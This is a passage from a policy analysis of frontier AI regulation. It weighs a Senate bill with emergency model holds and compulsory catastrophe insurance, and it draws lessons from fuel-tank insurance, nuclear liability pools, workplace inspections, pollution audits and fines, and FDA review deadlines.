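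Unlike a licensing system, the bill would put the burden of proof on the government. A licensing authority can hold a model because the developer has failed to show that it is safe, whereas the secretary would need evidence of a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws. In the two-error example, a 0.2% chance of danger was enough to justify holding a model for 90 days, but it might not satisfy this test. The bill would therefore delay fewer safe models than licensing would, but it would also allow the release of some dangerous ones that a licensing authority would stop.

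A developer that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That might not be enough by itself, because a model that brought in a tenth of a $50 billion annual turnover would earn about $14 million a day. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which would probably worry executives more.

Two other provisions could weaken oversight. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so a smaller model that proved dangerous would remain outside the law until Congress amended the law. The bill would also override the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The sponsors' summary lists no developer fee to fund the federal staff who would take over, so the under secretary's office would have to compete for regular budget funding.

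Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. A Republican objection then blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The Center for American Progress also mentions an AI Kill Switch Act. It regards this and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models and the president's power over them.

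## Insurance pools as enforcers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that approved a dangerous model could lose its licence. Insurers have good reason to examine developers closely because they would lose their own money if they misjudged one. But their scrutiny makes firms safer only if it outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates.

### Oversight against moral hazard

Trout calls the balance between these effects the *net regulatory effect*, meaning the reduction in harm from insurers' oversight minus the harm that moral hazard adds. (Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the research, but like other AI insurers it has an obvious interest in a law that makes developers buy insurance.)

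Insurers in other industries use several methods to reduce the risks they cover. Nuclear insurers inspect power stations and charge more when the results are poor. Cyber insurers may refuse to cover a company whose staff can log in with only a password. Car insurers developed crash tests before the American government did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer still.

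Insurance would not reduce harm if firms already knew their risks, could pay for all the harm they caused and expected to do so. It can help only where something makes firms too careless, such as limited assets, a race with competitors or an overconfident founder. Trout expects the largest gains for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, who cannot punish a company by taking their business elsewhere. Managers also find it easy to ignore a disaster that has never happened.

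### A flat premium and a risk-priced one

Whether insurance encourages care depends heavily on how the insurer sets premiums. Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover. A careful developer spends $10 million a year on precautions and has a 0.5% chance of a $2 billion accident, so its expected claim is $10 million a year. A careless one spends nothing and has a 2% chance, so its expected claim is $40 million. Four of the five are careful, and the insurer charges just enough to cover the claims it expects.

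| Pricing | Careful developer's premium | Careful developer's premium plus precautions | Careless developer's premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $16 million | $26 million | $16 million |
| Risk-priced | $10 million | $20 million | $40 million |

A flat-rate insurance pool is another public goods game, because each developer saves money by being careless. If the careless developer took precautions, everyone's premium would fall to $10 million, but that developer's total cost would rise from $16 million to $20 million. Any careful developer would save $4 million by becoming careless too. If they all did so, each would pay $40 million, twice what it would pay if everyone were careful.

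Risk pricing removes the problem because the careless developer pays for its own extra risk. The insurer does not need to measure that risk precisely. If a precaution costs $10 million and reduces expected claims by $30 million, any discount above $10 million makes it worth taking. But the discount must depend on the precaution. An insurer that charged by revenue or number of users might cover its claims while giving developers no reason to test their models.

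A deductible, the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself, can also help. With a flat premium and a $500 million deductible, a developer that dropped its precautions would expect to pay $7.5 million more in deductibles and $4.5 million more as its share of higher premiums, for a total of $12 million. That is more than the $10 million it saved. This works only if the developer can pay the $500 million.

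Compulsory insurance matters most for firms that could not pay a claim themselves. For example, an uninsured start-up with $400 million in assets would save $10 million a year by being careless, while its expected liability would rise by only $6 million. If it had to buy insurance priced by risk, the same carelessness would raise its premium by $30 million.

### When Michigan closed its fuel-tank fund

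Owners of underground fuel tanks have faced both kinds of pricing. US federal rules issued in 1988 required these owners, most of them petrol stations, to show that they could pay for cleaning up leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to help. An owner typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and a tax on fuel covered most of the cost.

By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared what happened next in the three states.

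Private insurers based premiums on risk. In 2004, one insurer's rates ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997, another refused to cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975. For a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks, replacing them a year earlier saved about $3,300 in premiums, while Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing the work forward cost about $2,700. An owner in a state fund would have paid the same cost without any savings on premiums.

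The table shows the average number of leaks and spills a year for every 100 sites.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 60.6% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46.2% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49.0% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But they fell furthest in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

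That estimate assumes that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by the same absolute amount as its neighbours' rates. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's without the switch, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites, and the switch would have prevented roughly 2,000 leaks. This is still a large effect, though the evidence comes from one change in one state.

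About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that closed. The two states lost a similar share of their stations, but those that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak. Private owners might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, which would exaggerate the improvement. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because owners risked a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and inspectors checked the ground whenever a station removed a tank.

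The state funds could have been stricter without changing their fees by refusing to pay owners who broke the technical rules. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that fund managers did not always use this power. Owners and legislators saw the payments as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have left polluted ground untreated. Managers of a fund that exists mainly to compensate people will often find it hard to punish them.

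Flat-rate funds also have political appeal. Michigan kept collecting its fuel fee after it repealed the fund (Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board, 2013). By 2018, the state again had a fund to reimburse tank owners, which received about $20 million a year from a fee of one cent a gallon, according to a presentation by Reisner (2018), who ran the authority in charge of the fund.

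Insurance may work better than the alternatives for petrol stations. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt, and can ignore safety rules that regulators do not enforce effectively. A government can monitor five or ten AI developers much more easily than it can monitor petrol stations.

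The evidence is also weaker for catastrophes. Trout lists storage-tank leaks among the catastrophic risks that insurance has reduced, but elsewhere defines a catastrophic accident as one costing more than $100 million, and the average leak cost $125,000. Insurers had thousands of leaks to learn from, and could set a good price from a tank's age, material and number of walls. Nobody knows which features of an AI model would predict a catastrophe as well as those features predict a leak.

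### Nuclear power's two layers of cover

A nuclear accident is a better comparison, because it is rare, expensive and harmful to outsiders. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made private investment more attractive by capping each operator's liability, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors.)

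The Act now provides two layers of compensation for victims. The first is $500 million of private insurance, which owners pay for every year. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that this amount covers each site, however many reactors it has. At the start of 2024, the requirement rose from $450 million, according to the American Nuclear Society. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, provides the cover.

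The second layer consists of *retrospective premiums*, which owners promise in advance but owe only if an accident costs more than the first layer covers. The owners then share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. A possible 5% surcharge would bring the total for both layers to more than $16 billion.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million, which leaves

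$9.5 billion / 95 = $100 million

for each reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says that owners need pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the money would take more than four years. This protects owners from a sudden bill, but may delay payments to victims.

If the harm exceeded both layers, owners would owe nothing more unless Congress decided otherwise. The Act sets out a procedure for Congress to approve further compensation but does not specify where the money would come from. According to the Congressional Research Service, no American nuclear accident, including the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, has done more public damage than the first layer could cover.

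The Act, as published by OpenJurist, requires operators of large reactors to buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers and to join the retrospective scheme. This solves the second-order free-rider problem, because an operator that refuses to pay cannot lawfully run its reactor.

The second layer does little to reward care, however, because it charges the same amount for every reactor. In the $10 billion example, the owner of the safest reactor in the country would pay $100 million, the same as the owner of the reactor that failed. This gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. But Congress added the layer in 1975, and Trout observes that the industry created no effective body to police itself until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Four years is a short time, but this is some evidence that a promise to pay after a disaster does not by itself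 persuade firms to supervise one another.

### What the insurers did and what the regulator did

After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies realised that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a *mutual*, or insurer owned by its policyholders. It covers policyholders' own losses, such as damage to a plant. It sells only to INPO members, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums.

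| Body | What it covers or oversees | When owners pay | What it can do about a careless plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers | Harm to the public, first layer | Every year | Add a surcharge after an inspection |
| Retrospective scheme | Harm to the public, second layer | After a large accident | Nothing |
| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited | Owners' own losses | Every year | Raise the premium |
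| INPO | Safety of operations | Every year | Give a poor grade and embarrass managers before their peers |
| NRC | Compliance with licences and safety rules | Every year, through fees | Fine the owner or shut the plant |

Trout calls the result an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation, but it is hard to tell how much insurance contributed. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, American Nuclear Insurers covered the plant's owners and the NRC licensed them, but neither insurance nor licensing prevented it. After the accident, the industry created INPO and the mutual while the government tightened its own rules, so a comparison like the one between Michigan and Illinois cannot separate their effects.

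There is good evidence that the insurers can tell safe plants from less safe ones. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, and its ratings agree fairly well with the NRC's reports and with INPO's private safety index. But the premium for the first layer averaged only about $1.5 million a site in 2025. Even doubling it would matter little to a large plant's owner, who would lose far more if the NRC shut it for a few days.

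INPO has also relied on the regulator's power. Trout recounts a case in which INPO helped force out the chief executive and chief operating officer of a plant's owner by giving damaging information to the NRC. Scholars of the industry argue that companies keep regulating themselves partly because they fear stricter government rules.

The difference in spending is also large. The NRC budgeted about $521 million for reactor safety in the 2026 financial year, and fees provided most of its total budget. Premiums for the first layer total around $80 million a year across some 55 sites, and must cover claims as well as inspections. Insurance probably made nuclear power safer, mainly by giving INPO some financial backing, but it worked alongside a much larger regulator that could close a plant.

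### What AI developers can insure

AI developers have nothing comparable. In December 2025, Trout reported that ordinary business policies probably covered most losses AI had caused so far, such as false information or copyright claims, although few of them mentioned AI. Courts tend to interpret vague policies in the customer's favour, so insurers had started to add explicit exclusions for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI, which those insurers could use from January 2026.

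Other insurers saw a chance to sell separate cover. They include specialist firms, such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer, and large companies such as Chubb and Munich Re. Their products cover small and medium-sized failures that harm customers.

Developers therefore entered 2026 with some cover for everyday mistakes and almost none for catastrophes. Existing policies nearly always exclude events such as war, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim. Excluding a risk creates no moral hazard, because the developer bears the loss if it can afford to, but it also leaves the insurer with no reason to inspect for that risk.

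### A narrow but expensive mandate

Trout argues that governments should make frontier developers insure against catastrophes, and contrasts two ways of doing it.

| Feature | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Risks | A wide range, mostly small | Specified catastrophes |
| Cover for each firm | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
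| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | No exclusions for the specified risks, such as help with biological weapons |
| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | A financially strong insurer that the developer does not own |

The weak version would probably change little. Insurers entering a new market often sell small policies and wait to see what claims arrive, which is cheaper than studying the risk first. The largest developers would use a *pure captive*, an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm. A captive satisfies the law but gives no outsider a reason to inspect the developer.

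The strong version of the case for insurance pools draws on conditions under which insurers have supervised well. Insurers watch a few large customers most closely, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more scrutiny than smaller ones. Mutuals and specialist insurers usually understand the business better. An insurer with no competitors also has more reason to pay for safety research, because no rival can use the results to take its customers.

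If courts judge negligence by industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer low standards, because better practice by one developer could expose the others to lawsuits. Under strict liability, better practice reduces claims for everyone, so Trout favours strict liability for these catastrophes.

Ordinary insurers would probably not sell this much cover. Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured, and most of the market to disappear above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if the developers did not. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion could afford that, but a smaller competitor might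 not be able to. Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less cover.

For the richest developers, the mandate would add little money for victims. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could already pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that private insurers could cover. The benefit would have to come from inspections, shared research and regular attention to disasters that managers prefer not to think about.

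A more serious problem is that the insurer would pay $2 billion whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $1 trillion. In the earlier example of a $500 million precaution that removes a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the insurer would save only $2 million in expected claims, so it would not offer a discount large enough to pay for the precaution. Trout argues that preventing insurable disasters should also help prevent larger ones. That is plausible for general measures such as protecting a model's weights, but less so for an expensive precaution against one extreme risk.

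### A pool with five members

An insurer usually relies on many customers who are unlikely to claim at the same time. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at 8% a year, they would pay $800 million in annual premiums. A single full claim would use up two and a half years of that income. If all five developers' models had the same flaw, or criminals found a method that worked on every one of them, claims could reach $10 billion, or twelve and a half years of premiums.

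Retrospective premiums could help, as they do for nuclear power, but AI developers might be less able to pay them. An American utility can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at another company's reactor. Japan, however, shut nearly all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. If a government responded to an AI disaster by suspending every frontier model, a company that sells little else would lose most of its income just as the premiums came due. Alphabet could still pay from its advertising revenue, but OpenAI might not be able to.

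Competition would also make a mutual harder to run. When the nuclear companies formed INPO, most of them served separate regions and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Each would want the mutual to apply stricter standards to its rivals than to itself. If insurance were mandatory, refusing to insure a developer could close it down, so established members could use safety as an excuse to keep out a newcomer. A developer refused coverage would need a way to appeal to a public authority.

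### Setting a price without past losses

Nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, scholars of insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that insurers could tell which developers are riskier, partly because of the record of cyber insurance. Trout discusses their objection and accepts that the problem is serious.

Cyber insurers have at least stayed profitable. In 2017, the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of premiums that year. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and premiums then rose too. But part of the profit comes from excluding the worst attacks or limiting payouts for them. Profit is also weak evidence of better security, because an insurer can make money from careless companies by charging them enough.

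Trout replies that crude prices can still be useful. If premiums rise with the scale of a developer's operations, releasing a model widely becomes more expensive, so developers may release fewer models or move more slowly. This is a fair point about how much developers deploy, but crude prices do not make them deploy more carefully. For that, the insurer would have to set conditions, such as particular tests or defences against hijacked AI agents.

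Insurers can also reduce claims without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information after an attack. An AI insurer might do the same after a near miss. Strict liability would weaken this temptation, since a victim would no longer need to prove carelessness. A mandate could also require insurers to pass incident reports to a regulator.

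Nuclear power gives some reason to think insurers can price such risks well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were pricing serious damage to a reactor core as a once-in-400-years event for each reactor. A government report had put it at once in 20,000 years. Later analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers may not have known more than the government, though, because they routinely charge extra for risks they do not understand.

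Insurers have also missed risks completely. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. If AI insurers reacted the same way under a strict insurance mandate, even careful developers would have to stop work until someone offered cover again.

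Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to prepare for unprecedented disasters. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance specialists would estimate how likely each was and how much it would cost. The teams would repeat this regularly. In a precedent from terrorism insurance, the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

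This would probably help insurers notice risks they had overlooked. But in the Atlanta exercise, insurers knew exactly what had happened and only had to estimate the cost. To give a careful developer a discount, an insurer must also judge how much the developer's precautions reduce the chance of a disaster, and a scenario cannot establish that, however detailed it is.

### Who keeps the expertise

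If a mutual hired most of the people who can evaluate a frontier model, the government might struggle to hire its own. Legislators might also see less need to pay for public inspectors once private ones existed. Trout calls this concern well warranted, but argues that private and public oversight can support each other. Insurers can try out safety standards that governments later make compulsory, and the threat of regulation can keep private supervisors honest.

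The nuclear example supports that answer only because the NRC kept its own experts and its power to close plants. A government that wanted a similar arrangement for AI could require developers to buy insurance and also charge them for public inspectors. The inspectors could look for problems the insurer had missed and act on dangers that would cost far more than its policies covered.

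## What inspections, approvals and fines achieved in other industries

Public inspectors are worth paying for only if they make firms behave better. Nobody has measured this for frontier AI, but economists have studied inspections, audits and fines in older industries, and in a few cases the firms that faced them were selected by chance. Those results are much more trustworthy because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison may find more accidents at inspected firms even if the inspections helped. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which concerns American workplace inspections, warns that adjusting for known differences between firms can still give highly inaccurate results.

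These industries also gave researchers far more to count than frontier AI does.

| Setting | What researchers studied | What they could count |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace inspections, California | 818 workplaces | Injuries and compensation costs |
| Pollution audits, India | 473 industrial plants | Measured emissions |
| Pollution fines, United States | 217 paper mills | Monthly discharges above a legal limit |
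| Medicines review, United States | 337 new drugs | Later safety warnings and withdrawals |
| Frontier AI | Five to ten American developers | Serious incidents, which are rare, and broken promises, which are hard to see |

### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen, all in high-risk industries. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival, although a study of this size could miss a small effect.

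The same three economists later studied a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they again found that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9%. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years.

A government could inspect AI developers repeatedly, as it does factories, and order them to fix what it finds. But if inspections reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by 9%, researchers couldn't detect the change by counting catastrophes, because they are too rare. Researchers would have to measure something more common, such as the share of promised tests that developers ran properly.

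The effect would not need to be as large as California's to justify the cost. Suppose careless AI development creates an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The 50 specialist inspectors in the earlier example, who cost $15 million a year, would justify their cost by reducing that loss by 1.5%, a sixth of the Californian effect. However, the comparison is generous to AI inspectors in one respect, because hazards are harder to detect in a model than in a workplace. Anyone trained in workplace safety can see that a saw has no guard, but experts may examine a model for weeks without learning what it would do if someone misused it.

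### Choosing where to look

Random inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the state's environmental regulator that doubled the rate of inspections at some industrial plants, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits the regulator's own inspectors chose.

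The regulator was already concentrating its visits on plants it suspected. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a weak effect. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

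The Californian results are consistent with this, because the agency there first limited the selection to dangerous industries and then chose workplaces within them at random. In their 2023 paper, Johnson and colleagues estimate that American federal inspectors could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted an inspection would do the most good.

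An AI inspectorate could easily visit every frontier developer, but it would have to choose what to examine, since a developer may run thousands of tests and use unreleased models for many kinds of internal work. Past incidents and tips from employees could guide most of those choices. Some random checks would still be useful, because a developer that could predict which records inspectors would read could tidy up those and neglect the rest.

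### Auditors who please their clients

Gujarat also relied on private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found this system "largely corrupted". Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher, and sometimes took no readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

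The researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants, 233 of which moved to a new system, according to the research funder 3ie. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent agency repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

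Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The audits gave the regulator better information without having to punish anyone, and plants that could no longer buy a false report had more reason to cut pollution.

Since plants faced all these changes together, the experiment cannot show what the central pool would have achieved alone. An auditor with a guaranteed fee has no reason to flatter the client, but also has no reason to work hard unless somebody checks the work. The repeated measurements may therefore have mattered as much as the source of the money.

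This is a problem for Illinois and the White House accord, which both leave AI developers to hire their own auditors. A legislature could instead pool the developers' payments and assign the auditors itself. Developers could then no longer reward leniency through their choice of auditor, even with only three qualified audit firms.

Checking the auditors of AI developers would be harder than checking those in Gujarat, where the agency could take another sample from the same chimney. A second team could rerun an automated test on the same model and compare the scores, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a developer's security would stop a foreign spy. The government could not infer from that disagreement that either had been lazy.

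### What one fine does to the neighbours

Fines can influence firms that never pay them. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills exceeded their limits on two common water pollutants 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines for these violations. In the year after a fine, the violation rate among mills in the same state fell by about two-thirds.

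Most of that fall came from mills that had only seen a neighbouring mill fined. Shimshack and Ward estimate that the regulator's tougher reputation accounted for a 64% reduction, which shrank to 27% in the second year. Formal warnings without a financial penalty had no detectable effect. Making a fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about another 1%.

The average fine was $48,000. Spread over all the recorded violations, this comes to

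24 × $48,000 / 423 ≈ $2,700

for each one. Such a small expected fine could deter a mill only if compliance was very cheap or if a fine brought other costs. Shimshack and Ward mention bad publicity, a worse relationship with the regulator, and the prospect of heavier penalties for repeat offenders.

The effect was also smaller in absolute terms than the percentages suggest. The average regulator recorded about two violations a year, so a two-thirds reduction meant one or two fewer. Regulators did not choose at random when to impose a fine. A state that had become more concerned about its rivers might have fined one mill while also putting pressure on others in ways the data do not record. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but not for every change in a regulator's attitude.

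Gray and Shimshack's 2011 review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concluded that monitoring and enforcement reduce total emissions as well as violations. Fines are a small part of what enforcement costs polluters. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* reports that federal enforcement in the 2011 financial year led to $168 million in fines but required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, over 100 times as much. A wider survey by James Alm and Jay Shimshack, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, adds that deterrence cannot fully explain why firms obey.

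Publicity can have a similar effect to a fine. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied press releases in which the federal workplace safety agency named employers that had broken its rules. Other nearby workplaces then became safer. Johnson estimates that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

### The monthly reports behind the fines

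Shimshack and Ward found that an extra fine improved paper mills' compliance far more than an extra inspection did. But the mills had to report their discharges to the regulator every month, and employees who falsified a report could go to prison. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year to check that the reports were accurate. The regulator therefore knew about violations without having to search for them, and the mills were aware of this. The finding doesn't establish that a government should spend less on inspectors and more on prosecutions.

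To look for signs of cheating, the researchers compared the mills' reports from months with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference. That supports the reports' accuracy, though the comparison would not reveal a mill that cut its pollution only during a visit. The study also cannot show what fines would achieve without inspections, because none of the regulators tried that.

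Monitoring also achieves little if nothing follows from the results. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 317 plants in the Gujarati city of Surat. Devices continuously measured particle emissions at plants in both halves of the trial, but only one half joined a market in which plants had to hold a permit for every kilogram they emitted and faced financial penalties for exceeding their permits. Those plants emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, which remained under the old rules. The continuous measurements made the market possible, but the plants emitted less because of the price.

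AI developers, like the paper mills, are few and watch one another closely, which makes fines more effective. Every developer's lawyers will have read California's complaint against OpenAI. But the industry has nothing like the mills' monthly discharge reports. The closest equivalent is the summaries of internal risk assessments that New York will require every three months, but these will describe judgements in prose, and there is no legal limit to compare them with. A legislature could bring AI closer to the mills by requiring developers to report which dangerous-capability tests they ran on each model and the scores, and by making executives personally liable for false reports.

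Small fines worked on paper mills, where managers were mostly deciding whether to maintain equipment they already owned. Such fines would be unlikely to work on a developer that could save $500 million by not complying.

### Drug reviewers and the deadline

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided whether companies may sell new medicines, and economists and political scientists have studied its decisions in unusual detail.

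In the 1980s, critics complained that the FDA reviewed drugs too slowly. Such delays can be fatal for patients with no other treatment. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications and hire more staff. In return, it had to decide 90% of applications on time, at first within 12 months for standard drugs and six for urgent ones. If it failed, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

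Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that opponents of the law feared a conflict of interest, because the agency would depend for money on the companies it regulated. The most disputed research concerns the deadlines. *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which leaves few others to compare them with.

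Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that drug reviewers bunched their approvals near their deadlines. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in its fourth. Among the 337 drugs they compared, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind of label, as other drugs did. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high.

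These effects are very large and may not be real. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli identify what they call clear errors in the data and say the analysis leaves out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they find the relationship is neither robust nor statistically significant. Few drugs are withdrawn, so reclassifying a handful can change the result.

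The best newer evidence comes from *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), which avoids this dispute by studying pressure that no law created. The paper covers drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Nearly 19% of them came in December, compared with an average of about 7% in other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, and before Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. In the United States and Europe, where the researchers had safety data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful side effects.

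Cohen and colleagues argue that reviewers rush to finish pending applications in December. The researchers found no evidence that companies had timed their applications to reach a decision that month, or that the drugs approved then were more novel. But reports of side effects are a crude measure of harm, since popular drugs attract more of them, and the American estimate is only weakly significant. The researchers also could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are generally too cautious, a hasty approval might do more good than harm.

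Fear of blame can make reviewers too cautious, but the December approvals suggest that they can also be too hasty. This can happen because the public can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. A government that reviews AI models will face both pressures, probably more strongly, because a frontier developer may lose its lead in a few weeks.

User fees are still a reasonable way to pay for reviewers, as long as the fees don't depend on speed. A developer's payment could go into a fixed budget that the reviewers keep whatever they decide and however long they take. Deadlines are harder to do without, because otherwise an official could block a model by never deciding. As a compromise, Cohen and colleagues suggest briefly holding drugs that were approved in a rush, to check them once more before they go on sale. Holding a model for a few extra days when reviewers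 cleared it on the last permitted day would burden its developer somewhat, but much less than a second full review.

### Is a model enough like a medicine?

The FDA decides whether to approve a drug only after the company has spent years testing it. According to Cohen and colleagues, human trials typically last five to ten years and involve thousands of patients, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them never reach the market. The agency then approves roughly 60% of the applications it receives. The FDA may therefore influence safety most before it makes any decision, because a company that needs approval must run experiments it might otherwise skip and must abandon drugs that fail them.

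Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, consider whether this would work for frontier models. They define *approval regulation* as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants permission partly on the basis of the results. They see several poor fits:

- A pill has a fixed chemical formula, but it is hard to define the product when a developer keeps updating its model and customers add their own tools and data.
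- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms from AI.
- The risks can spread from one system or user to others.
- Several companies may share responsibility for the finished product, so it is unclear which of them should apply for approval.

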